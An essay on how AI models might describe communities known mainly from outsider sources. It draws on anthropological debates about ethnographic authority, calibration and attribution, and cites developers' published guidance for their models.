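# How an AI model should speak about cultures it knows only from outsider sources

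## How anthropologists came to question the outsider's account

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will answer questions about almost any people on earth. For many small communities, and for many that Europeans once colonised, most of the text behind those answers came from missionaries, officials, travellers, journalists and anthropologists. An outsider source is an account of a community by a non-member, and an insider source is an account by a member, in any medium. People disagree about how a model should speak when its training text contains a great deal from outsiders and very little from the community. Some want it to answer plainly and state how confident it is, others want it to name whoever made each claim, and others want it to put the community's own accounts first. Anthropologists argued over much of this decades before language models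 existed, and many of the arguments used today come from that debate.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot what the Nuer, cattle herders who live along the Nile and its tributaries in what is now South Sudan, think of one man holding power over others. The best-known book about them, Evans-Pritchard's *The Nuer* (1940), begins with a survey of earlier writing that lists no Nuer author. European travellers came through by river between 1840 and 1881, and Evans-Pritchard thought their impressions superficial and sometimes spurious; the most accurate of them was Jules Poncet, an elephant-hunter. Military officers then wrote intelligence reports. Political officers contributed papers, among them Captain Fergusson, who published on the Nuong Nuer in 1921 and whom they killed in 1927. Missionaries compiled dictionaries, a grammar and a book of customs. Nuer people have written about themselves since,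 but a model whose training text relies on those older works, or on later books based on them, would answer the user's question largely from outsiders' accounts.

An AI model also answers without much record of who wrote its sources. Developers train a model on large amounts of text, adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, so that it gets better at predicting the next token, a short unit of text. A missionary's sentence from 1891 and a community member's sentence from last year adjust the same weights, and ordinary training keeps no record linking a weight to a document. Developers also split long books into pieces, so the model may be trained on a sentence from page 215 without the title page. Models can often attribute famous claims because the text itself repeats the author's name, as in "Evans-Pritchard argued that". If an encyclopaedia entry has already dropped the name, training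 cannot restore it.

The imbalance in who writes is better documented than the loss of names. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) reviewed the core text sources for language models at the time and found that people in relatively powerful social positions wrote a disproportionate share of the text, and that the sources favoured American and Western European perspectives. The finding mainly concerns news and similar English text. It doesn't include a count for any particular small community, and nobody outside the companies that build the models can easily make one. *'Simulacrum of Stories'* (2024) studied qualitative researchers' views on using models in place of human participants. These researchers worried that they could not tell whether the training data included a group's own perspective at all.

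### Men on the spot

Anthropological writing had its own ways of obscuring who was speaking, which the historian James Clifford described in detail. In *On Ethnographic Authority*, Clifford (1983) asked what makes readers accept a writer's account of another people as true. He called this ethnographic authority, after ethnography, the written description of a people's way of life, usually by someone who has lived among them. He argued that the grounds for this authority had changed several times and that none was as solid as it looked.

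At the end of the nineteenth century, scholars in London or Oxford built theories about humanity from facts sent in by missionaries, traders and officials abroad. The anthropologist James Frazer called such a correspondent the "man on the spot". Some of these men had been in the field far longer than the professional ethnographers who were beginning to appear, had better local contacts and knew the languages better. Scholars at home tried to control the quality of the reports they received. Edward Tylor, who became Oxford's first reader in anthropology, relied on a printed guide for observers called *Notes and Queries* and on trusted correspondents he had worked with for years, such as the missionary Lorimer Fison.

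Davidson (2003), in *The Legacy of Robert Henry Codrington*, describes how the Oxford linguist Max Müller sent one of Tylor's books to the Anglican bishop of Melanesia in 1865. Müller included his own review of the book to show how useful trustworthy observations of "savages" would be to science. The bishop was too busy and encouraged Robert Codrington to take up the linguistic work. Codrington later ran the mission's school on Norfolk Island for twenty years.

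In the preface to *The Melanesians* (1891), Codrington told readers that his time for learning had been too short, that he had a missionary's full share of biases, and that much of the darker side of island life had probably stayed out of his sight. He had tried to give the islanders' own account, taking down what they told him and translating what they wrote. He also quoted Fison's remark that a European who has lived among such a people for two or three years is sure he knows all about them, while one who has stayed ten, if he is observant, finds he knows very little and begins to learn. (Clifford credits the ten-year rule to Codrington himself; the words are Fison's.)

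Codrington was blunter in his letters. He complained that a traveller reads his own notions into what islanders do, and then "the philosophers at home quote him as an authority". He wrote of the newcomer to Melanesia that "he expects to see idols, and he sees them". Errors can enter a literature and stay there in this way. Codrington's own position was limited too because, as Davidson notes, he did most of his language research among students at the mission school, generally through Mota, which was a second language for many of them.

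### The fieldworker's claim

Bronislaw Malinowski, who worked in the Trobriand Islands off New Guinea during the First World War, did more than anyone to replace colonial residents' reports with anthropologists' own fieldwork. His *Argonauts of the Western Pacific* (1922) describes the kula, a system in which islanders sail long distances to exchange shell necklaces and armshells. In the introduction, he argues that an ethnographer should camp in the village, away from other white men, until people stop noticing him. He writes that the white residents he had met, some with years in the district, "hardly knew one thing" about the local people "really well", and that most were full of the prejudices of practical men. When a colonial magistrate later contradicted him about Trobriand ideas of paternity, Malinowski dismissed the man's view as that of a police court.

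He also argued that no ethnography has unquestionable scientific value unless a reader can separate what the writer saw and what local people said from what the writer inferred. He thought historians who were secretive about their sources would be laughed at, and he saw no reason to excuse ethnographers. So he printed a dated list of the kula events he had witnessed, including a failed attempt in September 1915 to sail to the island of Kitava with the chief To'uluwa.

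Yet in the same introduction, Malinowski wrote that the Trobrianders obey the tribal code but "do not comprehend" it, much as they obey their instincts without being able to state a law of psychology. He argued that nobody inside an institution sees the whole of it, so the ethnographer has to make the general inference. There is some truth in this, since a soldier may know very little about how an army works. But it ranked the new fieldworker above the people he described as well as above the missionary. Clifford observes that anthropologists after Malinowski grew suspicious of "privileged informants" and preferred their own methodical observation.

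Later ethnographers did not make a habit of listing the events they had witnessed, because once readers took fieldwork for granted, a single sentence about it was enough. Clifford's example is Godfrey Lienhardt's book on Dinka religion, which opens by stating that it rests on two years' work between 1947 and 1950. Long fieldwork has kept its prestige, and Hann and James, in *One Hundred Years of Argonauts*, still call Malinowski's standards the discipline's gold standard.

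By Fison's reckoning two years was just long enough to be confidently wrong. Clifford lists six shortcuts that made such a stay look sufficient for a book about a whole people:

- Training stood in for time. A professional with the latest theory and a relativist attitude could claim to reach the heart of a culture faster than an amateur who had lived there for decades.
- Fieldworkers had to "use" the local language without mastering it. Margaret Mead defended this in 1939. Robert Lowie disagreed, pointing out that no one would trust a translation of Proust by someone with an equivalent knowledge of French.
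- Watching counted for more than asking, which suited people who could not yet follow the answers.
- Theory told the researcher what to collect. Kinship terms and genealogies, for instance, seemed obtainable without a deep command of the language.
- One institution, such as the kula or a single ritual, stood for the entire culture.
- Writers described everything in the "ethnographic present", a tense in which a year or two of observation reads as the way things are, and they left history out.

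Clifford's leading example is Evans-Pritchard's book on the Nuer, which he calls "a kind of miracle". The government of the Anglo-Egyptian Sudan asked for the study and paid for most of it, shortly after its forces had defeated the Nuer. In 1930 government troops surrounded the camp where Evans-Pritchard was staying, searched for two prophets and took hostages. People refused to answer his greetings. On his second visit he asked a man named Cuol for the name of his lineage. Cuol asked what he would do with it and whether he would take it back to his country, and then asked for tobacco. Clifford says the research took eleven months. Evans-Pritchard said it took about a year, over four visits, among some 200,000 people, and he did not consider a year adequate. He had no interpreter at the start and never managed to train regular informants, so he resorted to watching camp life from the door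 of his tent.

Evans-Pritchard put all of this in the introduction so that readers could judge which statements were well founded. The tone changes as soon as the main text begins. The Nuer are "at heart" herdsmen, and they have "profound contempt" for peoples with few cattle. These are unattributed generalisations, which ascribe a belief or an attitude to a whole people without saying who reported it. Clifford picks apart a later paragraph about the *diel*, members of a tribe's dominant clan. It starts with a concern about translation and includes the claim that Nuer find the idea of one man lording it over others repugnant. It then switches to the second person, briefly casting the reader as a Nuer aristocrat, and ends with villagers clustering round the great man like cattle.

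That paragraph answers the question the chatbot was asked earlier, and it may well be right. But a reader of the book reaches it about two hundred pages after a frank account of hostility, illness and bad conversation, while a chatbot's user is likely to get the answer without that account.

### Four modes of authority

Clifford sorts the ways an ethnographer can earn belief into four modes. Every ethnography mixes them, he thinks, though one usually takes control.

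Writers who claim experiential authority ask to be trusted because they lived in a place and developed a feel for it. Clifford cites Colin Turnbull's *The Forest People*, about the Mbuti of the Congo forest, as an example. But readers can't check that feel for themselves. In a 1931 review of Mead's book on New Guinea, Alfred Kroeber noted that she had had "only six months to learn a language" and enter a whole culture. He still found her picture wholly convincing, which suggests that vivid writing can persuade even an expert.

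Interpretive authority treats a culture as a text and the ethnographer as its skilled reader. The standard example is Clifford Geertz's *The Interpretation of Cultures*, especially its essay on the meaning of the Balinese cockfight. An ethnographer writes down what someone said on a particular afternoon, takes the notebook home, and there treats the remark as evidence about a culture. James Clifford argues that the ethnographer then no longer needs to report who said it. Since a text must have an author, writers supply one, such as "the Balinese", "the Nuer" or "the Dogon". Clifford draws on the anthropologist Dan Sperber, who analysed sentences of this kind and found that they have no specified speaker.

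Raymond Firth, who worked on the Pacific island of Tikopia, described how his friend Pa Fenuatara told a houseful of people that a spirit had been at his fishing nets and made them soft. When Firth asked whether this was traditional knowledge, Pa Fenuatara said it was his own thought, then added, laughing, "My own piece of traditional knowledge." A fieldworker who forgot to ask could easily have recorded one man's idea as a belief shared by the Tikopia.

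An anthropologist who relies on dialogical authority presents the conversation itself in the text. Vincent Crapanzano's *Tuhami: Portrait of a Moroccan* presents a series of interviews in which two people work out a shared version of reality, and the anthropologist is visibly unsure of himself. Clifford likes the approach but doubts that it settles much. A writer can present a dialogue and still control both speakers, as Plato did with Socrates and his partners. The man being interviewed also tends to become a spokesman for Moroccans in general. Even presenting two voices may simplify what happened. Victor Turner spent eight months discussing Ndembu ritual in what is now Zambia with the healer Muchona and the schoolteacher Windson Kashinakaji. Kashinakaji recast Muchona's technical language into prose that Turner could follow, but Turner wrote the episode up as a portrait of Muchona.

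Under polyphonic authority, anthropologists share authorship with the people they write about. The title page of *Piman Shamanism and Staying Sickness* lists an anthropologist, Donald Bahr, together with Juan Gregorio, a shaman, David Lopez, an interpreter, and Albert Alvarez, an editor. The last three belonged to the people outsiders called Papago, now the Tohono O'odham. The book keeps Gregorio's statements separate from Bahr's commentary throughout, so readers can see exactly where one man's explanation becomes a claim about a culture. Clifford still called full plural authorship a utopia, because an anthropologist starts such projects and ends up editing them, and whoever chooses a quotation always uses it for their own purposes.

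Clifford's history complicates the division between outsider and insider sources, because older books by outsiders are full of insiders' words. Malinowski printed many pages of dictated spells, including some he admitted he did not understand, and Clifford suggests that Trobriand readers might find the interpretations tiresome but the spells still evocative. Local people also steered the research. In West Africa, Dogon authorities closely monitored what Marcel Griaule's team learned, and when, over several decades. A rule that discounts every book by a foreigner would also discount much of this material.

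### Said, *Writing Culture* and the fear of having nothing left to say

Clifford mostly criticized how books get written. The literary critic Edward Said had already made a broader criticism in *Orientalism* (1978), which takes an epigraph from Marx: "They cannot represent themselves; they must be represented." Said argued that European scholarship and literature on "the Orient" always worked from outside. The Orientalist, he wrote, "makes the Orient speak" for the benefit of the West. According to the summary in Literariness' *Analysis of Edward Said's Orientalism* (2020), Europeans had built this way of representing others into their disciplines and institutions since at least the eighteenth century, as part of their cultural dominance. An honest scholar with excellent Arabic could therefore add to the problem even if every sentence was accurate, because the problem lay in who was describing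 whom, and for which readers.

One of Said's examples was the *Bibliothèque orientale*, an encyclopaedia compiled by Barthélemy d'Herbelot in the seventeenth century. Said argued that it made anyone who wanted to get at the Orient pass through the scholar's "learned grids and codes". He was much less definite about what to do instead. He thought perhaps the most important task was to ask how one could study other peoples without repressing or manipulating them, but he left that task to others. Clifford seems right that Said cast radical doubt on the old procedures without proposing new ones.

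Anthropologists questioned the outsider's account at a ten-person seminar in Santa Fe in 1984, and two of the participants, Clifford and Marcus, edited the resulting book, *Writing Culture* (1986). Its essays treat ethnographies as things their writers construct. Clifford's introduction calls them "fictions", from the Latin for shaping, but he also wanted to keep some of the word's sense of untruth, since every account depends on leaving voices out. He considered ethnographic truths partial, both because they are incomplete and because they come from someone with commitments. Anthropology, he wrote, "no longer speaks with automatic authority" for people it had defined as unable to speak for themselves. Gordon's *Writing Culture, Writing Feminism* criticized the book in turn, beginning with its cover photograph, in which a white man writes while an Indian man looks on.

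If every account is a partial construction, it may seem unclear why Codrington's, written after years with Melanesian students, should be trusted over that of a traveller who saw idols because he expected to. Some of Clifford's colleagues feared "the collapse of clear standards of verification". He answered with the example of Richard Price, who studied what the Saramaka of Suriname, whose ancestors escaped from slavery, know about their eighteenth-century wars. Old men pass this knowledge to younger kinsmen a little at a time, preferably just before dawn, and always hold most of it back. No complete version exists for anyone to collect. Price published what he had as openly marked fragments and described the conditions under which he had learned them. Clifford concluded that being candid about the limits of an account does not commit anyone to the view that nothing certain can be known about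 other people.

This seems right but incomplete. A partial account can still be true, and readers can still check whether a writer knew the language, how long he stayed, and whether later visitors or the people themselves confirm his account. Free (1990), in *Written or Living Culture?*, a response to this literature that returned to Evans-Pritchard's book, granted that ethnography is writing, apart from films, photographs and the spoken word. That does not make one description as good as another. The worry does show how much Clifford's remedy requires of the author. Price could be candid about the conditions of his research because he had been there and remembered them.

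### What a model could claim

A language model has no such conditions to report. It cannot claim experiential authority because it has done no fieldwork, although it may have picked up the tone of fieldworkers from their prose. It engages in dialogue only in a limited sense, since its user may well be another outsider, and whatever a Nuer user tells it in one conversation will not ordinarily reach the next person who asks. Its answers most resemble writing based on interpretive authority, including the habit of attributing every opinion to "the Nuer". But Geertz was interpreting things he had seen and heard, and could in principle have gone back to his notes, whereas the model starts from the finished text. It comes nearest to the polyphonic mode when it uses retrieval, looking up documents while answering and quoting named people from them. Clifford's caution still applies in full there,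 because something has to choose the quotations.

An AI model is more like the scholar who stayed at home. Tylor and Frazer also relied on other people's reports to write smooth generalizations about peoples they had not lived among. The comparison is useful but inexact in several ways.

If a report from Fison puzzled Tylor, he could write and ask what Fison had meant, and he had years of letters from which to judge Fison. A model answering from its weights has no correspondents to question or judge. A Victorian compiler could also show his references, and a sceptical reader could trace them back to the missionary or the elephant-hunter. Such a model can offer a citation, but it generates the citation in the same way as the rest of the answer, and the cited work may have played no part in producing the claim. Retrieval helps only with the documents it fetches.

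Selection is another problem. Codrington complained that scientific men fitted their evidence to "preconceived ideas of what savages ought to be". He could point to those ideas because they were in print under their authors' names, mostly as theories of social evolution. No one deliberately decides which reports about the Nuer a model will favour. Repetition matters a lot, so a claim copied into a hundred web pages may count for more than one made carefully once, even if all hundred pages go back to a single dry season in the 1930s. Developers' choices also matter. *Toward Cultural Interpretability* (2024), a proposal for studying models with the tools of linguistic anthropology, warns researchers that these systems are "not objective" and reflect the business logic and language ideologies of Silicon Valley. This gives a model a standpoint of sorts, but one much harder for readers to recognise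 than Codrington's, because he told them he was a missionary.

Some of the differences favour the model. A compiler in 1880 had the reports and little else. A model's training text can include Evans-Pritchard's introduction as well as his generalisations, Lowie's joke about Proust, Clifford's essay, and whatever members of the community have since published in reply. Researchers can measure whether any of this material affects the answers users get. They can also ask a model thousands of factual questions, record the confidence given with each answer, and count how many answers were right, which no one did with Tylor or Frazer.

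## The view that a model should answer plainly and say how sure it is

Since researchers can score a model's answers, the simplest proposal is to aim for a good score. When a user asks what the Nuer think of one man dominating others, the model should give the answer the evidence supports, with as much confidence as the evidence allows. It should say without hedging that the Nuer have long herded cattle, say "probably" where the evidence is decent but thin, and admit when it doesn't know. The standard here is calibration, which is the match between stated confidence and how often the speaker is right, regardless of who made the claim. If a model is well calibrated, about 80 per cent of the claims it calls 80 per cent likely are true.

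Defenders of this view point out that a source's general reliability does not settle whether a particular claim is true. Evans-Pritchard rated the elephant-hunter Poncet above the other early travellers, but if later observers have confirmed something Poncet wrote, most users gain little from hearing that he wrote it. Many users also have a practical reason for asking. A nurse asking whether a hospital meal will offend a Nuer patient needs to know how likely that is, and a history of military intelligence reports in the Sudan would only slow her down.

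A model can follow this advice and still take account of who wrote what, because a claim's author is evidence about whether it is true. Geertz himself once wrote, in a passage that The New York Review of Books quotes, that anyone who knows how an ethnographer sees himself can roughly predict his account of any tribe. A report that a writer would have made anyway tells readers very little about the tribe. Probability theory can express how little:

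*odds after the report = odds before it × (chance of the report if the claim is true ÷ chance of the report if it is false)*

Suppose a traveller who expects idols reports them in 90 per cent of the villages that have them and in 80 per cent of those that don't. His report multiplies the odds that a village has idols by 1.125, so a reader who started at 50 per cent should move to about 53. Suppose a long-term resident also reports idols in 90 per cent of the villages that have them, but in only 10 per cent of the others. Her report multiplies the odds by nine, so the same reader should move to 90 per cent. A model could do this weighing before it answers and give the user only the resulting probability, as a forecaster gives the chance of rain without listing the weather stations.

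The calculation requires information about sources that training tends to lose. A model with no record of whether a sentence came from the traveller or the resident cannot weight it properly, so its plain answer may be wrong. Copies cause a further error. If the model treats a copy of the resident's report as a second, independent witness, it will multiply the odds by nine twice and end up at nearly 99 per cent.

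### Knowing a people without being one of them

Some people would object that only members can really know how a community thinks, however carefully an outsider weighs the reports. Geertz's *From the Native's Point of View* (1974) is a well-known reply. Several years earlier, Malinowski's widow had published his private field diary, in which he was rude about the islanders he lived with and often wished he were somewhere else. Anthropologists had credited their understanding of other peoples to an unusual gift for empathy. Readers of the diary argued about Malinowski's character, but Geertz thought it more important to ask how he had learned anything about how Trobrianders think if he lacked that gift.

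Geertz answered with a distinction taken from the psychoanalyst Heinz Kohut. An experience-near concept is one that people would naturally use to describe what they and others around them feel, think or imagine. An experience-distant concept is one that specialists use for scientific, philosophical or practical purposes. "Love" is experience-near, while "object cathexis", the psychoanalyst's term for emotional investment, is experience-distant. Nirvana is experience-near for Buddhists, but "religious system" is experience-distant for most peoples. The difference is one of degree, since "fear" is nearer than "phobia", and neither kind is better. An ethnographer who uses only near concepts gets lost in local detail, and one who uses only distant concepts produces jargon. The ethnographer's task is to connect the two, so that an account of witchcraft is confined neither to a witch's own terms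 nor to a geometer's abstractions.

This helps explain why Geertz believed that "you don't have to be one to know one". People use their own experience-near concepts without noticing that they are concepts at all. Of course the gods are powerful, a believer might think, or why would anyone fear them? Such a person has the idea but may never have needed to describe it. An outsider can study it through things that are out in the open, such as words, images, institutions and behaviour. For Geertz, understanding other people's inner lives is more like seeing a joke or reading a poem than like achieving communion with them. (The sociologist Robert Merton also argued against the idea that only members can know a group.)

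Geertz's argument is fairly encouraging for language models, because he held that understanding a people depends on reading their words, names and proverbs in the light of one another rather than on communion with them. A model has the right sort of material for this, at least for peoples who have written a lot. But Geertz did his reading while living among Javanese, Balinese and Moroccans, and he thought their acceptance of him had allowed him to develop the skill. And for a small community, the training text may include few proverbs and many summaries by ethnographers. Geertz defended the outsider who studies what people say and do, so his argument gives much less support to someone who has only read another outsider's conclusions.

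### The same standard for every society

Defenders of plain answers can also appeal to equal treatment. Imagine a chatbot that cheerfully explains why Americans put candles on birthday cakes, but begins every answer about the Nuer with a warning about colonial sources. After twenty such answers, a user might conclude that Americans are ordinary people with customs and that the Nuer are a mystery. The developer may have meant the warnings as a form of respect, yet they mark the Nuer as exotic. (How readers actually react to caveats is a separate question, which experiments can answer.)

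This is a good argument against hedging according to the type of society, but it doesn't mean a model should be equally confident about all of them. Much of what outsiders know about Nuer marriage goes back to a few observers, while the evidence on American marriage includes census returns, court records and a great deal of writing by married Americans. A model that applies the same standard of evidence to both will express less confidence about the Nuer, and its users may still think the Nuer are mysterious.

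Attaching each hedge to a particular claim would reduce the problem. The model can state with certainty that the Nuer herd cattle, while expressing doubt about how they feel towards neighbours who have none. It should also hedge claims that writers seldom qualify. "Americans value individual freedom" is as much an unattributed generalisation as "the Nuer think", and it covers more than 300 million people. Treating all societies equally would probably lead models to hedge more about large, familiar ones and less about small ones.

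### What developers tell their models

The two developers with the best-known public guidance, OpenAI and Anthropic, both lean towards plain answers. In the 27 October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) ranks the possible outcomes when a model is unsure. A confident right answer is best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and, worst of all, a confident wrong answer. Needless hedging therefore makes a right answer less good. But the ranking has no numbers, so a model can't use it to work out how likely an answer must be to be right before giving it.

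OpenAI also wants its models to mention uncertainty whenever doing so would or should change what the user does, and to be more careful when a mistake could do serious harm. By default, they should use phrases such as "I think" or "If my sources are correct" and avoid percentages. These phrases sound more natural in conversation but make calibration harder to check, because nobody has agreed how often a claim marked "I think" should be right.

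OpenAI tells its models to be fair by applying the same reasoning and standards across similar situations. Its example is a proof of Pythagoras' theorem that should get the same mark whether the student is called Mike or Maria. The rule concerns decisions about people, so extending it to descriptions of whole peoples goes beyond what OpenAI wrote. The comparison is also imperfect because the evidence about two societies is almost never identical in the way the students' proofs are.

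In its brief guidance on cultural difference, OpenAI says that a model presenting "less mainstream cultural, religious, or political traditions or institutions" should give proper cultural context and represent the group with respect. OpenAI doesn't say for whom a tradition has to be less mainstream. Its example is a question about the jirga, a council of elders that settles disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan, where it isn't a fringe institution. OpenAI rejects an answer that tells Afghans they should probably replace jirgas with modern courts. The answer it approves explains what a jirga does, says that people value it for "locally trusted, culturally rooted decisions", and notes that some rulings have been criticized on human rights grounds.

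That is a respectful and useful answer, but it doesn't specify which people value jirgas or who reported that they do. OpenAI is stricter about motives elsewhere in the Spec. When a user asks why one company wants to buy another, the approved answer begins with "There are reports suggesting", and OpenAI marks a flat statement of the company's reasons as a violation. A model should arguably be at least as careful about a community's reasons for keeping an institution as about a company's reasons for a takeover.

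According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company updated the Spec on 18 December 2025 and again on 18 August 2026. Neither summary mentions a change to the guidance on cultural traditions. The August update clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which could matter a good deal here because someone who asks which idols a Melanesian village worshipped assumes, like Codrington's newcomer, that it worshipped idols.

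Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude, which describes the values and behaviour it wants from the model, on 21 January 2026 (Nolan, *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, 2026). In its announcement, Anthropic says it wants Claude to meet high standards of honesty, speak frankly, and treat users as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them. That counts against burying an answer in warnings. The announcement contains no guidance on how to describe other cultures. Anthropic says it generally prefers to teach Claude the reasons behind its values and let it exercise judgement.

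Neither company claims that its models always behave as it intends. Anthropic warns readers to remember the gap between intention and reality, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Spec as a target. In tests that OpenAI published in March 2026, overall compliance with the Spec was 72 per cent for GPT-4o, an older model, 89 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking and 87 per cent for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Those figures cover many kinds of behaviour, including tone and personality, so they are weak evidence of how the models answer questions about the Nuer or the jirga.

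### Practice, belief and interpretation

The main objection to the plain view is that a model can be calibrated only on questions that have a correct answer. Ten participants in a rite may give ten accounts of what it means, and an anthropologist may give an eleventh that none of them would recognise. It's unclear what it would mean for a model to be 70 per cent sure of any of these. But many questions about culture are not like this, and it helps to separate claims about observable practice, claims about what people believe, and interpretations. Geertz's essay contains examples of all three.

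Geertz reports that Balinese parents name their children by birth order. They use four names, meaning roughly "first-born" to "fourth-born", and then start again, so a fifth child is another "first-born". Stillborn children count, so a "second-born" may be older than a living "first-born". Anyone can check this practice by asking Balinese families about their children, and a model can sensibly be 95 per cent sure of it. The model should still give a date and allow for exceptions. Geertz wrote that "all" Balinese receive such names, but he also said he was simplifying, and he was describing a time when families were large and many infants died.

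Even a checkable claim can mislead without context. Geertz knew a man from the Beni Yazgha tribe who lived in the Moroccan town of Sefrou. His workmates in Fez called him a Sefroui, after the town. In Sefrou, people from outside his tribe called him a Yazghi, and fellow tribesmen used still narrower names, depending on how closely their own group was related to his. In Egypt he would have been a Maghrebi, a North African. A model's statement that he is a Yazghi would be true in one setting and odd in another. Adding "probably" wouldn't improve it, so the model needs to include who calls him that.

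Claims about belief are harder. In Java, Geertz met a young man whose wife, the centre of his life, had suddenly died. The man greeted everyone with a fixed smile and apologised formally for her absence. "That is what you have to do," he told Geertz, "be smooth inside and out." A model can draw at least three claims from this, and they deserve different levels of confidence:

- The man said it. Geertz heard him, so this is close to certain, apart from any doubts about the translation.
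- The man believed it. This is likely, since he was visibly trying to live by it.
- Javanese people believe it. One widower cannot establish this. Geertz had other evidence, including long conversations with peasants, tradesmen and labourers, but he also wrote that they were constantly discussing what the key terms meant.

The last of these claims would have a right answer if the model made it more precise. Some proportion of adults in that town in the 1950s would have agreed with the widower, and a model could estimate it, though the estimate would be hard to score because nobody took a survey. The same is true of the question about Nuer attitudes to powerful men. A calibrated answer might be that many Nuer in the 1930s probably disliked the idea of one man lording it over others, which is weaker than Evans-Pritchard's sentence and easier to defend.

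The objection is strongest when it comes to interpretation. The Balinese word *lek* is usually translated as "shame". Geertz argued that it is closer to stage fright, the fear that a person will botch a public performance and let the individual show through the role. His evidence was largely his wider view of Balinese life as a kind of theatre, which in turn rested on details such as *lek* and the birth-order names. He acknowledged this circularity and thought that all interpretation works this way, as when a critic reads a line of Keats in the light of the whole poem. In another essay, *Thick Description*, he had treated anthropology as a search for meaning rather than laws.

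Some readings of *lek* are wrong. If a model said that *lek* meant joy, any Balinese speaker could correct it. Researchers could also describe embarrassing situations to Balinese speakers, ask which ones involve *lek*, and see whether "shame" or "stage fright" better predicts the answers. A model can reasonably have a degree of confidence about the result. It is much less clear that any test could show that the Balinese are, as Geertz put it, a more "dramaturgical people" than the Javanese, because a critic could accept all of his observations and still prefer another description.

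Calibration could still work for interpretations if they were scored by how many specialists accept them. A model could then be 70 per cent sure that most anthropologists of Bali agree with Geertz about *lek*, and be right or wrong about that. But for many communities nearly all the specialists have been outsiders, so a model could match their opinions perfectly and still describe the community in a way its members reject. The same problem arises with claims about belief whenever test writers take their answers from the old ethnographies.

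OpenAI's guidance suggests a better approach, which is for the model to present its answer as subjective instead of uncertain when a user asks for an opinion. A model that says "*lek* probably means stage fright" treats an interpretation as a fact that someone might later confirm. It would be more accurate to say that translators usually choose "shame" and that Geertz, an American anthropologist who worked in Bali, thought "stage fright" was closer. The model can be almost completely sure of that statement, but only because it attributes the interpretation to Geertz.

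## The view that every claim should name who made it

Supporters of attribution want models to tell the user who made a claim about a community, when, and from what position, as they might for Geertz's reading of *lek*. They base much of their argument on how sentences such as "The Nuer think..." work.

Clifford noticed that ethnographers seldom claimed to know what a particular person privately believed or felt, yet readily attributed beliefs and feelings to entire cultures. According to Sperber, such sentences have no specified speaker because they blend what the ethnographer asserts with what informants asserted, and the reader can't separate the two.

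Sperber's *On Anthropological Knowledge*, first published in French in 1982, traces the habit of leaving claims unattributed to free indirect speech, a device novelists use. In "Peter walked to the window. It was raining now", the second sentence seems to state a fact about the weather but gives Peter's impression, which may be wrong if he is hallucinating. Sinclair's *The Present Tense Again* (1993) quotes an ethnographic equivalent from Roger Keesing, who worked in the Solomon Islands: "Adalo, like the living, crave pork." Adalo are ancestral spirits, and Keesing was reporting what islanders believed about them, without endorsing the belief or saying which islanders had told him.

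Readers can usually supply the missing "they say" when a sentence is about hungry ghosts. They have more trouble with a sentence like Evans-Pritchard's "Through the sacrifice man makes a kind of bargain with his God." Sperber asks whose assertion this is. Evans-Pritchard didn't believe that God bargained with the Nuer, and he didn't quote any Nuer as saying so. Sperber concludes that the sentence is a compromise between Nuer thought and the ethnographer's means of expressing it.

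A language model is likely to state claims without naming who made them, for several reasons. Reference books and textbooks are full of such claims. Fifty texts may repeat a claim while only two or three name the person who made it, so training reinforces the claim far more than the name. Unattributed claims are also short and smooth, which people who rate answers during training probably like. Evans-Pritchard had already condensed set phrases, chance remarks, answers to questions and his own impressions into his generalisation, and a model condenses such generalisations further.

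### Rewriting one sentence

Suppose a chatbot writes, "The Nuer regard sacrifice as a ransom paid to God." The obvious source is Evans-Pritchard's *Nuer Religion* (1956). Sperber analyzes the relevant pages closely, so a reader can use his analysis to restore most of what the sentence leaves out.

1. Add the reporter: "Evans-Pritchard wrote that the Nuer regard sacrifice as a ransom paid to God." Anyone who checks this will find that he was more cautious. He wrote that it "appears to be regarded" as a ransom, and he meant the kind of sacrifice that Nuer call *kuk kwoth*.
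2. Add the date: "In 1956 Evans-Pritchard wrote that the Nuer he had known in the 1930s appeared to regard one kind of sacrifice as a ransom." The reader can now ask what has changed since.
3. Add the informants. Evans-Pritchard's main illustration is one man, who kept repeating a phrase that Evans-Pritchard translated as "the ransom of their lives with cattle".
4. Add the setting. The man's relatives suspected that he was destroying the herd because he loved meat. He answered by going through the serious illnesses in the family and describing the ox he had sacrificed for each.

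The full version might read: "In the 1930s the British anthropologist Evans-Pritchard heard a Nuer man defend himself to relatives who suspected he sacrificed so many cattle because he loved meat. The man kept repeating a phrase that Evans-Pritchard translated as 'the ransom of their lives with cattle'. From this and other evidence, Evans-Pritchard concluded in 1956 that the Nuer appeared to regard such sacrifices as a ransom."

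The setting matters because it gave the man a motive for making the remark. Sperber suggests that the man may have been quoting a traditional formula, so that his critics would have to either challenge tradition or leave him alone. If so, the phrase is good evidence of what a Nuer man could respectably say about sacrifice, but weaker evidence of what he thought.

Even the word "ransom" needs to be attributed to Evans-Pritchard, who chose it to translate *kuk*, a word that also covers buying and selling. Sperber thinks "ransom" brings in Christian connotations that don't belong. The rewritten passage also needs the words "and other evidence", because without them it would suggest that a general claim about Nuer religion rested on one man's excuse, which would be unfair to Evans-Pritchard.

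### Dates, persons and places

In *Time and the Other* (1983), Johannes Fabian gave another reason to include the date. Birth (2008) explains in *The creation of coevalness and the danger of homochronism* that Fabian compared "The X are matrilineal" (they trace descent through mothers) with "The X were matrilineal". The present tense implies that the X always have been and always will be matrilineal, while the past tense lets a reader ask whether the claim was true at the time. Fabian also thought the present tense concealed how ethnographers had learned what they knew. They had shared time with people, sitting and talking with them, and then written as if those people lived outside time. He called this shared time "coevalness" and accused anthropologists of denying it.

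Sinclair thought Fabian had the effect of tense backwards. People ordinarily use the present tense to report a live argument, as in "Fabian argues", and it brings everyone into one conversation, whereas the past tense is more likely to shut people out. Biologists also use the present tense for viruses. Sinclair has a point, since a model that put everything about the Nuer in the past tense would suggest that they had died out. But he also listed five things that anthropologists do in the present tense, including recording visible facts, reporting speech and stating their own theories. He warned that readers can confuse them, especially when nobody names the speaker, which is a reason for attribution even for someone who rejects Fabian's argument, as Sinclair did. He wanted every writer to be clear about "the status, origins and authority" of each statement.

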